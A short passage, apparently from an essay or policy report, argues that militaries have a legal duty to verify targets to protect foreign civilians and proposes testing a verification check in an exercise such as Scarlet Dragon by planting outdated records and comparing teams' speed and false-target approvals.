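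The objection is stronger for safeguards that mainly protect foreign civilians, because they take up the army's time and staff but mostly benefit other people. For these safeguards, the law matters more than self-interest, because an army has a legal duty to verify targets even when its enemy ignores that duty.

Armed forces could measure how much a particular check slows teams down and how many errors it prevents. In an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon, they could plant outdated records among the practice targets, randomly assign teams to work with or without the check, and record how long each team takes and how many false targets it approves.
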